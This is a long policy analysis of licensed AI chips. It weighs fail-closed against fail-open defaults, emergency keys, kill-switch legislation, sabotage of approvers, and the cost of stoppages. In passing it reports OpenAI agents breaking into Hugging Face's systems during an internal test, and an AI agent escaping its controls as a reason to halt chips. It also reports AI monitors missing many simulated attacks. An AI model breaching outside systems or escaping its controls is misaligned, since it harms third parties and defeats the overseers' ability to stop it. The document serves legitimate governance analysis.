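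## Reduced operation and emergency overrides

Disputes between approvers are tense partly because a chip does nothing without a valid license. Designers could lower the stakes by letting the chip do some work after its license lapses. They could also give someone an emergency way to restart the chip, or to stop it before its license expires.

### Between stopping and running freely

| After a lapse, the chip allows | What continues | What stops or suffers | What the chip must be able to check |
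|---|---|---|---|
| Any work at low speed | Every kind of job, slowly | Services that need quick answers, very large jobs | Its own speed |
| Any work in small clusters | Small jobs of every kind | Large training runs, models too big for one cluster | Which chips it is connected to, and how fast |
| Approved models only | Models on a signed list | New or altered models | The identity of the model and its software |
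| Everything except training | Services based on existing models | Development of new models | What kind of calculation it is performing |

A lower speed is the easiest option to build, because the chip needs no information about the job. In the earlier example, a data center with 100,000 chips took about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. At a tenth of the speed it would take about 290 days, long enough for most absent approvers to return. But a hospital's software would slow down just as much, and an owner with ten times as many chips could still finish the run in about 29 days.

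Nvidia uses a penalty of this kind in its virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual computers share one chip. Each virtual computer borrows a license from a license server for a fixed period and tries to renew it before the period ends. If the server is unreachable, the license stays valid for the rest of the period. A virtual computer without a license keeps running, but the software reduces its performance, for example by limiting how many images per second it can draw. Customers can host the license server themselves, so they don't need a connection to Nvidia. The penalty works for a seller who wants to be paid, because users with slow graphics will soon want a license, but the owner of a smuggled AI chip might accept reduced performance.

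A limit on cluster size is more selective, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while a small group of chips can run a finished model. At the same rate per chip, a 64-chip cluster would need about 124 years to perform 10^26 operations. O'Gara and colleagues suggest enforcing such limits by encrypting the connections between chips. Each chip could share keys only with its own cluster, so it couldn't read data from chips outside it.

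The chips would also have to limit how much data leaves each cluster, or an owner could join a thousand small clusters into a large one. Suppose each cluster has an outgoing connection of 100 megabits per second. Language models produce text in units called tokens, each about four bytes, so the connection could carry about three million tokens a second, which is plenty for 64 chips. Clusters training a model together would have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, an update that size would take about 44 hours to send. But researchers have developed training methods that need much less communication, so a limit that is safe when the chip ships may later be too high.

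### The baseline ruleset

The baseline ruleset, which is the fallback after a lapse in the flexHEG reports, combines two of these modes. An appendix to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that the baseline always allow any work in a small enough cluster. The baseline could also allow workloads that an authority has signed as safe, such as a particular model with particular safeguards, or a common scientific simulation.

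The appendix argues that restricting very small computations would be largely futile, because anyone determined to run a dangerous one could find unrestricted chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests setting the size limit to match the computing power malicious actors could get anyway, such as small clusters of consumer chips.

The baseline protects owners from the approvers as well as from outages. Both reports compare it to a bill of rights, since no later decision by the approvers could take away the uses it covers. For example, a government could not use the license system to suppress a small model everywhere.

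If authorities signed most popular models as safe, chips that only serve those models could run under the baseline all the time. Their owners would need a license only for general-purpose work, such as developing a new model, and existing services would keep running if a license lapsed. Who signs the models would then matter a great deal, because a state that could approve its own workloads could exempt a forbidden project by declaring it safe.

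A good fallback also weakens the threat of refusing to sign. In the earlier bargaining example, suppose the fallback gave A 45 units and B 25 if they failed to agree. A would then receive 60 units from a deal, compared with 40 if the chips stopped and 65 if they kept running. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline that allowed most uses other than research and development could make a separate extension rule unnecessary. States might also give up their vetoes over new rules more readily, since they could let their chips revert to the baseline if they disliked a rule. However, Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

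### What a chip cannot recognize

A device can check fairly easily whether a model is on a signed list by computing a short digital fingerprint of the model and its software and comparing it with the fingerprints on the list. But if a hospital corrected a fault in its software during an outage, the fingerprint would change, and the chip would not run the new version until the approvers returned and signed it.

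Judging an unfamiliar computation is much harder. Aarne and Petrie point out that a ruleset enforced entirely on the chip would need a program that can tell whether any computation is dangerous, using only technical information the chip can verify. The danger often comes from what people do with the results. The same model could help a company find security holes in its own network or help a thief find them in someone else's.

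An owner could also divide forbidden work into permitted pieces. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a mixture of experts, a system made up of several neural networks that each handle certain kinds of input. If the owner trained each network as a separate job, every job could stay within the size limit, and the chips could not easily detect that the networks belonged together. According to the report, using smaller networks would probably make the whole system less capable, so lowering the limit would recover some of the protection. The report also suggests that regulators look for large numbers of similar training runs, but regulators may be unavailable after a lapse.

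Developers could use similar tricks to get around a rule that allows everything except training. In one common training method, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model based on the scores. The attempts are ordinary use of an existing model, so chips blocked from training could still do much of the computation, while a smaller number of unrestricted chips made the adjustments.

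### A fallback that nobody can repair

Approvers normally make owners install a repair by letting the old version of the rules expire. They can't do that with an irrevocable baseline, because the chip runs the baseline after everything else has expired. An owner who found a loophole in it could refuse every later update and keep using the loophole for the life of the chip. Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline very hard to build into early flexHEG devices and suggest that later versions could add one.

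Permanent approval of a model carries a similar risk, because people may not discover everything a model can do until long after its release. Suppose authorities sign a model as safe in 2027, and in 2029 a researcher finds a way to make it help design a pathogen. Chips with that approval in their baseline could still run it in 2032.

One remedy is to start with few permissions and add more over time. Aarne and Petrie call a ruleset that can only become more permissive a "ratchet". Owners would have good reason to install updates that let them do more. In one scenario, the first restricted devices would go to data centers that serve approved models. The rules would forbid all other large workloads, and approvers would gradually add exceptions. Approvers could also put a new permission in the same update as a repair that closes a loophole, so that an owner who wanted the permission had to accept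 the repair. This would not persuade an owner who valued the loophole more than the permission.

Developers could apply more pressure through the models. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the devices on which companies develop advanced models could send them only to devices that can prove they have a recent enough update. An owner who kept a faulty baseline would then be limited to older models.

The approvers could instead give the baseline its own expiry date, perhaps five years after manufacture. They could then replace a faulty baseline, but if they were absent or deadlocked on that date, the chips would stop after all.

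### Research chips and critical services

Aarne and Petrie's proposal to limit vetoes to research chips requires a way to tell those chips from the ones that serve finished systems. The manufacturer could fix each chip's category permanently, which would be hard to evade but would prevent owners from moving chips between uses as demand changed. If the approvers assigned the category in each license, owners could move chips more easily but would have a reason to misdescribe research clusters.

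Companies would be even more tempted to label their work "critical." A cloud company that runs a hospital's software and a shopping assistant on the same chips could claim that the hospital makes the entire data center critical. A stricter rule would require separate chips for the hospital, but some of them would sit idle most of the time.

Many critical services may be small enough to avoid the problem. A hospital service that needs 200 chips could run on four 64-chip clusters under the baseline, without any special category, as long as its model fits on one cluster. A national service that needs thousands of connected chips would have to rely on the list of approved workloads or a longer license.

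The separation would not stop all research either. A model that can write code and plan experiments can help develop its successor while running on chips that only serve existing models. The restrictions would still prevent those chips from training the successor.

### Emergency licenses and keys

Some urgent work, such as screening drugs at the start of an epidemic, would be too large for small clusters and too new for the approved list. To allow for such work, the approvers could arrange in advance for someone to restore full operation without them.

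Approvers could sign emergency licenses ahead of time and seal them. Without a seal, the owner could use them at any time, like ordinary spare licenses. A paper envelope or a safe would show that somebody had opened it, but might not keep the owner out. Encryption would be stronger, with the owner storing the encrypted licenses and several custodians each holding part of the decryption key. The custodians could release the existing licenses but not create new ones. Sealed licenses, like others signed in advance, would not work with Petrie's random-challenge security blocks.

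Alternatively, the chip could accept an emergency license with fewer signatures than usual. Petrie and Aarne envision flexHEG updates that need different approvers for different purposes and depend on other conditions, so an emergency quorum would fit their design. In the earlier example of five approvers with independent failures, cutting the quorum from three signatures to two would reduce the time without a quorum from about five minutes a year to less than two seconds.

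But if two signatures are always enough for an emergency license, any two approvers can license chips whenever they like. Two approvers who failed to persuade the other three could call the deadlock an emergency. An emergency license therefore has to be more limited than an ordinary one, covering fewer days or only certain chips.

A local emergency key would work even if a site had lost contact with everyone. The operator would keep the key in a secure device and use it to sign a short-term license for its own chips. The chips would enforce a time limit and record each use in a log that the operator couldn't alter, and the approvers would review the log before the next ordinary renewal. In the 100,000-chip example, a 72-hour emergency license would allow about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 limit. Ten in a row would reach the limit, so the chips would also have to refuse a second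 emergency license until they had received an ordinary one.

A 72-hour emergency license allows the chips to run for as much extra time as a three-day grace interval, but someone has to declare the emergency and answer for that decision later.

### Emergency access in hospitals

Hospitals use this kind of accountability to protect patient records. Many record systems let a doctor open a file without the usual permission, a procedure called "breaking the glass", named after the glass cover on a fire alarm. The doctor gives a reason, the system records who opened which file, and privacy staff can investigate afterward. US health privacy rules require hospitals to have a procedure for emergency access to electronic records.

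In an emergency, hospitals let staff open patient records first and review the access afterward, because a delay could kill the patient. Improper access usually harms only one person, and the hospital can discipline the employee responsible. The same reasoning supports an emergency key for chips that run a hospital's software.

The case for allowing emergency overrides and reviewing them afterward is much less convincing for a large training cluster. The owner might be a government that no reviewer can punish, or a company that expects the new model to be worth more than any fine. Once the model exists, its owner can copy it, so a finding that the emergency was false would come too late. The threat of withholding the next license would also do little to deter an owner who plans to leave the licensing system.

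Later review also works only if overrides are rare. If staff use the emergency override hundreds of times a day, nobody can examine every case, and the override becomes routine. If approvers went offline every month, operators would come to treat the emergency key as routine too.

### The always/never problem

Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never" dilemma. The United States fits coded locks to nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use, but a lock could also block legitimate use if an attack killed everyone able to supply the code.

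Britain gives more weight to ensuring that its submarines can always fire their missiles when needed. Each submarine carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter resembles a sealed emergency license. Before using it, the commander must find out whether the government still exists, reportedly in part by checking whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

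A submarine commander wants the right answer to that question, but a chip owner who would profit from an emergency may not. The owner can block the approvers' messages to make it look as if a working signing office has burned down. An override that works when the approvers are absent therefore rewards anyone who can fake their absence. It also rewards attacking the approvers, since an attack would free the attacker's chips instead of stopping them.

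Requiring proof that approvers are unavailable shifts the problem to whoever provides the proof. Approvers who are offline can't sign a statement saying they are, so another party would have to sign it. If chips can run on that party's signature, it has become an approver too, and it can also go offline or come under pressure.

A better defense is to make the override worth little to someone trying to cheat. Few people would attack a signing office to gain three days of operation in small clusters. Time limits also help more with chips than with warheads. A forbidden training run takes weeks, so a short override can expire before it finishes, whereas a nuclear weapon does its damage at once. The epidemic example is the hardest to accommodate because an emergency license broad enough for a large and unfamiliar drug-screening job would also allow many forbidden jobs.

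### Stopping chips early

Approvers may also want to stop a chip before its license runs out. A hostile owner could block the order, but in other emergencies the owner will probably want to stop the chips too, such as when a thief has taken over a customer's account or an AI agent has escaped its controls.

OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output on the company's own computers within 35 seconds of a halt order. Stopping a chip with a seven-day license renewed daily would take six to seven days. OpenAI can act this quickly because it both issues the order and controls the computers. A regulator facing an uncooperative owner would have to wait for the license to expire.

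A fast stop also depends on a fast decision. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an AI monitor at OpenAI alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. They must therefore pause it even if they are unsure, but someone still has to be there to do so. OpenAI says its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would not need a responder.

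OpenAI introduced these procedures after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would be enough time to stop a job with a system that takes 35 seconds, but not by waiting for a license that takes a week to expire.

Monitors can also miss an attack altogether. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, in work published with the risk report for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of them in all ten. If nobody notices a problem, nobody will order a stop, and an expiring license won't help if the approvers keep renewing it.

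An early stop can be much narrower than halting the chips. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, one agent or a company's entire account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs, so the chips remain available for other work.

Location checks could let regulators stop an unwilling owner's chips faster. A flexHEG could restrict itself unless it regularly exchanged signals with a trusted server nearby. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that whoever ran the server could then shut down a particular device by refusing to answer it. If the device needed an answer every hour, a refusal would take effect within about an hour. However, an hour-long network fault would also restrict every device that relied on the connection, and isolated sites couldn't use the method at all. To prevent abuse, the paper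 suggests anonymous signals or servers run by several states. Either would also make it harder to stop one chip quickly for a good reason.

The flexHEG design rules out remote destruction of the chips. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and, as an option, permanently disables the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The design would keep this mechanism separate from the processor that handles licenses and updates, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A mistaken stop order would then interrupt the owner's use of the chips without destroying them.

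### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, would require some companies to be able to stop their AI systems. It applies to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a system's output, cut off its users and shut it down. The bill doesn't mention chip licenses, and a company could comply using software alone.

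The department would have to consider graduated measures, several of which resemble the reduced modes described above. A company might slow a system down, limit its computing, disable one capability or suspend the system. It might also move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version, which a license check on a chip could not arrange by itself. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

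If the department determined that a serious incident had occurred, it could order the company to act in proportion to the danger. Serious incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, loss of control over a system, and unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would automatically fail.

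Under the bill, AI systems keep running until the department issues an order, as they would under a fail-open rule. After an order, the restrictions stay in place if officials do nothing. If a government shutdown then closed the responsible office, a company with a good case would have to turn to a federal appeals court.

An order would still work only if the company obeyed it. Defying one could bring a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that just met the $500 million threshold. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its system would take in more each day than the maximum penalty. The government could also sue, but a fail-closed chip would stop without a lawsuit.

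Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. That was two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, so drafting began before the disclosure. The bill might not have covered the breach, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

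*AI kill switch bill is dead* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog, reported in September that Senator Rand Paul had blocked Senator John Kennedy's attempt to pass kill-switch legislation quickly. But the House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu still hopes to pass it before this Congress ends in early January. If that fails, he would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where House Democrats will hold the majority and have elected him to chair their caucus.

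## Sabotage and coercion through the license system

To stop AI chips in a dozen countries today, an attacker would have to attack data centers in every country, or the power and networks that supply them. If the chips were fail-closed and depended on the same approvers, the attacker would only need to keep the approvers from signing until the licenses expired. The attacker could destroy their keys, cut their communications or threaten the people who sign. Accidents can also take approvers offline, but an attacker can choose the most damaging time and interfere with repairs.

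A fail-open chip that stops only on a signed order has the opposite weakness. An attacker who prevents the approvers from issuing orders can keep every chip running, including the ones the approvers wanted to stop.

| Attack on the approvers | Fail-closed chips | Fail-open chips with a stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy every copy of the key | All stop, permanently if nobody can replace the key | Nobody can stop any of them |
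| Cut communications | All stop as their licenses run out | Stop orders don't arrive |
| Steal the key | The thief can license forbidden work | The thief can stop legitimate work |
| Coerce enough signers | The attacker decides whose chips run | The attacker decides whose chips stop |

Theft is dangerous whether chips stop or keep running by default. A chip with no remote control would be immune to every attack in the table, but nobody could stop it from a distance.

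The two defaults attract different attackers. If chips keep running by default, an owner who wants to evade a stop order only has to block it from reaching their own chips. In the earlier 100,000-chip example, that would let the owner finish a forbidden training run about once a month. Sabotaging a system that stops chips by default stops everyone's chips, so it appeals most to attackers with few licensed chips to lose, such as an extortionist or a state whose own chips no longer check for licenses.

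With seven-day licenses renewed daily, an attacker targeting communications would also have to keep the approvers cut off for more than six days, while engineers and probably security services tried to reconnect them. The keys need the strongest protection because an attacker would have to destroy them only once.

### Defending the keys

Extra backups of a key make it less likely that every copy is destroyed, but they raise the risk of theft. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of destroying any one copy and a 1% chance of stealing it, and the attempts are independent. With three copies, the attacker has a 0.1% chance (0.1^3) of destroying all of them and about a 3% chance (1 − 0.99^3) of stealing at least one.

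A technique called secret sharing reduces both risks. It can split a key into five shares so that any three can be used to rebuild it, while any two reveal nothing about it.

| How the approver stores the key | Chance of losing it | Chance that a thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 10% | 1% |
| Three full copies | 0.1% | 3% |
| Five shares, any three of which rebuild it | 0.9% | 0.001% |

The inputs are invented, and assuming independence is as optimistic here as it was for outages. If the backups are encrypted, as Petrie recommends, a thief would also need the decryption key, but so would the approvers after a disaster. Shares are also inconvenient, because three custodians have to cooperate to restore the key. In the simplest version, the whole key then exists in one place for a short time.

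Petrie recommends signing with hardware security modules, certified devices that use a key without revealing it. They typically cost tens of thousands of dollars each, which is little for a government. Many erase their keys when they detect tampering, so even a failed theft can destroy a key. The burglar defenses on ICANN's safe similarly kept out its own staff in 2020. A module also signs for anyone with the right credentials, including an official acting under threat.

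A quorum helps with threats because the attacker has to coerce several approvers. If attackers can put b of the n approvers out of action, the remaining n − b must still be enough to sign, so k can be at most n − b. If they can take control of c approvers, k must be greater than c, or they could issue licenses themselves. Both conditions can hold only if

n ≥ b + c + 1

A 3-of-5 quorum therefore withstands an attack on any two approvers, whether the attacker wants to halt licensing or forge licenses. Withstanding an attack on any three requires a 4-of-7 quorum. The two extra approvers mean two more sites to guard and probably two more governments that have to agree on the rules. Adding them inside one country would achieve much less, because its government could order all the approvers there to sign or to stop signing.

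Petrie also suggests different keys for different batches of chips, which limits how many chips one stolen key can unlock. Separate keys also limit sabotage, since if 40 equal batches each had their own key, destroying one key would stop only 2.5% of the chips. However, the approvers would have to store the keys separately, or a saboteur could destroy all 40 in one break-in. In Petrie's 2025 design the public key is part of the wiring, so each batch would also need its own version of at least one mask, the stencil that prints a layer of the chip. Masks for advanced chips are expensive, which favors a few large batches.

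Batches have a political cost too. If each country received its own batch, approvers could halt one country's chips without touching their own.

Backup communications look cheap by comparison. CSIS estimates that 100 to 500 trusted servers around the world for checking chips' locations would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Relays that deliver licenses instead would probably cost a similar amount.

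### Locks turned against the owner

An attacker might also stop licensed chips without interfering with the approvers. One security goal in Petrie's 2025 paper is to prevent anyone from using the security blocks to halt legitimate work, leak data or alter calculations. Petrie warns that someone could add a backdoor for such a purpose during design or manufacture, which could stop a chip even if its license were valid.

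The main strength of the 2025 design is that someone unlocking a chip has to defeat most of its blocks. This does not protect against sabotage, because a saboteur needs to stop only a few. The blocks of the main design also all trust the same approvers, so adding blocks does not make the chip less dependent on a key.

Petrie's defense is to audit the final design, then take apart and photograph a random sample of finished chips. If someone had altered 1% of a shipment, a sample of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one altered chip. At roughly $30,000 per chip, the inspection would destroy about $9 million worth of hardware. Each customer's shipment would also need its own sample, since a saboteur might alter only the chips going to one country.

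*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a design for blocs that distrust each other. Each bloc would supply its own security processor for every device, and the device would lock down if the two processors disagreed. This would prevent either bloc from secretly permitting forbidden work, but it would also let either bloc sabotage the other's chips by hiding a flaw in its own processor that makes it disagree on purpose. The design also adds expense; in the paper's example, overhead rises from 5% to 10%.

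### What a day without AI chips would cost

The simplest measure of a stoppage's cost is the rent customers would have paid for the idle chips. Calculating this requires estimates of how much AI computing is running and its rental price.

Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates by comparing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running, assuming chips start running three months after they are sold. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were therefore about 4 million.

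Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, or about 1.26 a quarter. At that rate, sales in the first three quarters of 2026 would be about 5.0, 6.3 and 8.0 million H100-equivalents, bringing the total to 39 million by the end of September. With the same three-month delay, about 39 million should be running at the end of December 2026.

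A rough check supports the 8 million figure. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. That is a quarter of the 8 million, and Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a price of $2.82 an hour for an H100 and $3.68 for the newer B200. A B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so it costs about $1.60 an hour per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's spending suggests a figure in between. The company reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that its fleet grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, so OpenAI paid about $2 an hour for each.

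The daily rental value of all the chips is then

39 million × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $1.9 billion

Prices of $1.60 and $2.82 would give $1.5 billion and $2.6 billion. Most of Epoch AI's chip counts could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which widens the range to $1–4 billion.

A complete stoppage would require every running chip to be fail-closed and to rely on the same approvers, so partial stoppages are more realistic. The next table applies the $2 price to several partial stoppages, using two figures from Epoch AI. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing at the end of 2025, and 72% of the computing shipped since 2022 went to the United States.

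| Chips that stop | H100-equivalents | Rental value per day |
|---|---|---|
| One data center with 100,000 H100s | 0.1 million | $4.8 million |
| One of 40 equal batches | 1 million | $47 million |
| OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 | 1.7 million | $82 million |
| All chips outside the United States | 11 million | $520 million |
| All chips owned by the five companies | 28 million | $1.3 billion |
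| All AI chips | 39 million | $1.9 billion |

Rent probably understates the harm, because customers rent chips only when they expect the work to be worth more than the price. They would also struggle to find replacements. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. But a training run can resume from its last saved state, so its owner loses time but not the saved work.

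The harm would extend well beyond the companies that build the leading models. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects the rest went to smaller language-model companies and to uses such as biology, robotics and systems that recommend posts and advertisements. OpenAI, one of the five, serves around one billion users.

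Nvidia lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems among the products that contain its chips. The proposals cover AI chips in data centers, so they would not apply to most of these products. A scanner with its own processor would keep working, but a hospital that sent its scans to a data center for analysis might lose that service.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The rental estimate leaves out knock-on losses, which made up most of the cost when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update on July 19, 2024, and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million over five days.

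If a typical office computer costs $1,000 and lasts three years, it costs about $1 a day. Five idle days for 8.5 million computers would then cost about $43 million, less than a hundredth of the Parametrix estimate. Most of the loss came from disruption to flights, hospital appointments and payments that depended on the computers.

AI chips would have a much smaller multiplier because their time is already expensive and some of their work can wait. But if the total loss were only three times the rent, a complete stoppage would cost $5.6 billion a day, slightly more than Parametrix's figure for the entire CrowdStrike outage.

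CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers needed repair by hand. By the company's count, 97% of the affected systems were working again six days later. Chips that stopped because communications were cut could restart as soon as new licenses arrived. But if attackers destroyed every copy of a key built into the chips' wiring, the owners would have to replace the chips. At the current growth rate, replacing 39 million H100-equivalents would take about nine months of the world's production. Manufacturers would have to change the masks first, because the chips on their production lines would contain the same useless key.

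### Objections from industry and abroad

In 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that built-in controls of this kind "create single points of failure" and would help hackers. It compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. Its main precedent was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and according to CSIS, foreign companies won customers by selling alternatives without government access.

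Nvidia is right that a shared key can be a single point of failure, and Petrie's own warning about destroyed keys supports this. Nvidia's objection to secret backdoors applies less to licensed chips, because buyers would know about the license. Nvidia's chips also already rely on a central key, which the company uses to sign firmware. A thief with that key could sign a harmful update, but owners could decline to install it, whereas they could not protect themselves from a missing license in the same way.

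Castro responded to the CNAS and RAND proposals with a diplomatic objection in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* (March 2024). Castro argued that foreign customers would worry that the US government could shut down their computing unilaterally. American officials had recently raised the same fear about Chinese access to port cranes and connected cars, so Castro thought they could hardly expect other countries to accept that risk. Even close allies "might" find it hard to accept. Castro was predicting the reactions of governments that had not yet been asked to accept such a system. Castro was less troubled by RAND's other idea, which was to limit which chips can communicate. That limit would not let anyone shut down a cluster later.

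China's reaction the following year fits the prediction. In July 2025, according to CSIS, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Officials cited claims by US experts that the chips could track their users or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the H20 had a backdoor. A rumored shutdown feature was enough to disrupt H20 sales, which the US government had allowed to resume only weeks before the summons.

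CSIS also describes Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidering purchases of the American F-35 fighter, partly because they worried that the US could control the jet through its software. Cost and a wish for independence also played a part. No government is known to have disabled an ally's F-35, but buyers can act on the fear of a shutdown even when none has happened.

### Equipment and services cut off from afar

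Companies have used remote control over customers' equipment and accounts in real disputes.

In spring 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city, and shipped some of it to Chechnya. CNN reported that the 27 stolen machines included combine harvesters that would not start because they had been locked remotely. The lock was meant to keep thieves from using the machines, much as a license is meant to keep people from using smuggled chips. CNN's source said the thieves were looking for someone to bypass the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

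In November 2024, some solar inverters, which convert a solar panel's output into the kind of current a building uses, stopped working in the United States and elsewhere. Reuters later reported that the shutdown came from China and led to a commercial dispute between Deye, the Chinese manufacturer, and Sol-Ark, an American supplier. Reuters could not determine how many inverters were affected. Sol-Ark said it had no control over inverters that did not carry its brand, so the owners of those inverters could not rely on it to turn them back on. A dispute over chip licenses could leave customers in the same position if the seller and the approver blamed each other.

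Microsoft's suspension of email and other services to Nayara Energy in July 2025 is closest to the situation Castro feared. Nayara runs one of India's largest refineries and is partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Microsoft acted after the European Union sanctioned Nayara, although neither India nor the United States had imposed the same sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi and turned to an Indian email provider. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

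Microsoft's action affected one company and could be reversed quickly, and Nayara could find another email provider in the meantime. The owner of a licensed chip could also go to court, but could not switch to an approver whose key the chip did not hold. If licenses lasted seven days and were renewed daily, a week without renewal would be just long enough for the chips to stop.

### Testing the case for shared control

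Defenders of licensing can reply that several states should share control, for example through Aarne and Petrie's rule that a license from any one major state is enough.

This arrangement, in which any one approver can issue a license, protects fairly well against a unilateral shutdown. An ally that had fallen out with Washington could get its licenses from another approver, and a saboteur would have to stop every approver from signing. But k is then 1, so by the quorum formula the system can't withstand the capture of one approver, and a thief with a single key could license any chip in the world. A 3-of-5 quorum is much safer against theft, but any three governments could shut down another country's chips by refusing to sign, and those three might well be allies.

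Shared control also has to cover every way the chips could be shut down. If approvers in five countries issued the licenses but the manufacturer alone signed the firmware, the manufacturer's government could order it to write an update that disables the chips. Owners could refuse the update only if their licenses didn't require the latest version. A flexHEG whose updates need several states' signatures would avoid this problem. The CNAS design would not, because a manufacturer or a single regulator would renew its licenses. Castro was responding to that kind of proposal, and the reply that control can be shared does not defend it.

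A government can already control chips on its own territory by using courts and police or cutting the power. The United States could use these powers over most of the world's AI computing without a license system. A US-controlled license system would add most to its power over chips abroad, which amount to about 11 million H100-equivalents with a rental value of $520 million a day. The owners of those chips would benefit most from shared control of the licenses, but a US government that wanted licenses to enforce export controls would have especially little reason to offer it.

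## Comparing a wrongful stop with unlicensed running

When approvers are offline, a fail-closed chip will sometimes halt legitimate work, and a fail-open chip will sometimes continue a job that the approvers needed to stop. A designer who could estimate how often each mistake would happen, and how serious it would be, could work out which default does less harm.

### The break-even formula

Suppose a license lapses. Let q be the probability that the chips really need to stop, for example because the approvers have found a forbidden training run and refused to renew. Let H be the net harm that stopping would avert in that case, and C the cost of a wrongful stop. On average, stopping averts qH and wastes (1 − q)C, so it is the better default when

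q/(1 − q) > C/H

The two defaults do equally well when q = C/(C + H).

If C is $3 billion, about six days' rent for all the AI chips outside the United States, and H is $300 billion, the break-even q is 3/303, or about 1%. Stopping would then be better even if 98 of every 100 lapses were false alarms.

The result depends on how long the stop lasts. If every AI chip had a three-day buffer and the approvers closed for 43 days, as the US Commerce Department did in 2025, the chips would sit idle for 40 days. The lost rent would be about $76 billion, which would raise the break-even q to 20%.

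It depends even more on H:

| Net harm averted by a needed stop (H) | Break-even q if C is $3 billion |
|---|---|
| $3 billion | 50% |
| $30 billion | 9% |
| $300 billion | 1% |
| $3 trillion | 0.1% |
| $30 trillion | 0.01% |

### Where the formula breaks down

People who work on AI risk could defend any row of that table. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) assumes at least a 10% chance that an uncontrolled AI race would end in catastrophe. It cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a paused AI race, uses 25% as a low case and 75% as a high one, and describes both as scenarios, not estimates. All these figures are for a whole race, and stopping one group of chips would avert only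 part of the risk. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how large that part is.

A second problem is that q and C depend on the default, because attackers can cause lapses. Suppose 100 licenses lapse at large data centers, and two of those lapses call for a stop. A wrongful stop costs $3 million and a needed one averts $300 million, so the break-even q is again 1%. Since q is actually 2%, the designer makes the chips fail-closed. Saboteurs who want to shut down data centers then cause another 200 lapses. Now only two lapses in 300 call for a stop, so q falls to 0.7% and fail-open is the better default under the formula.

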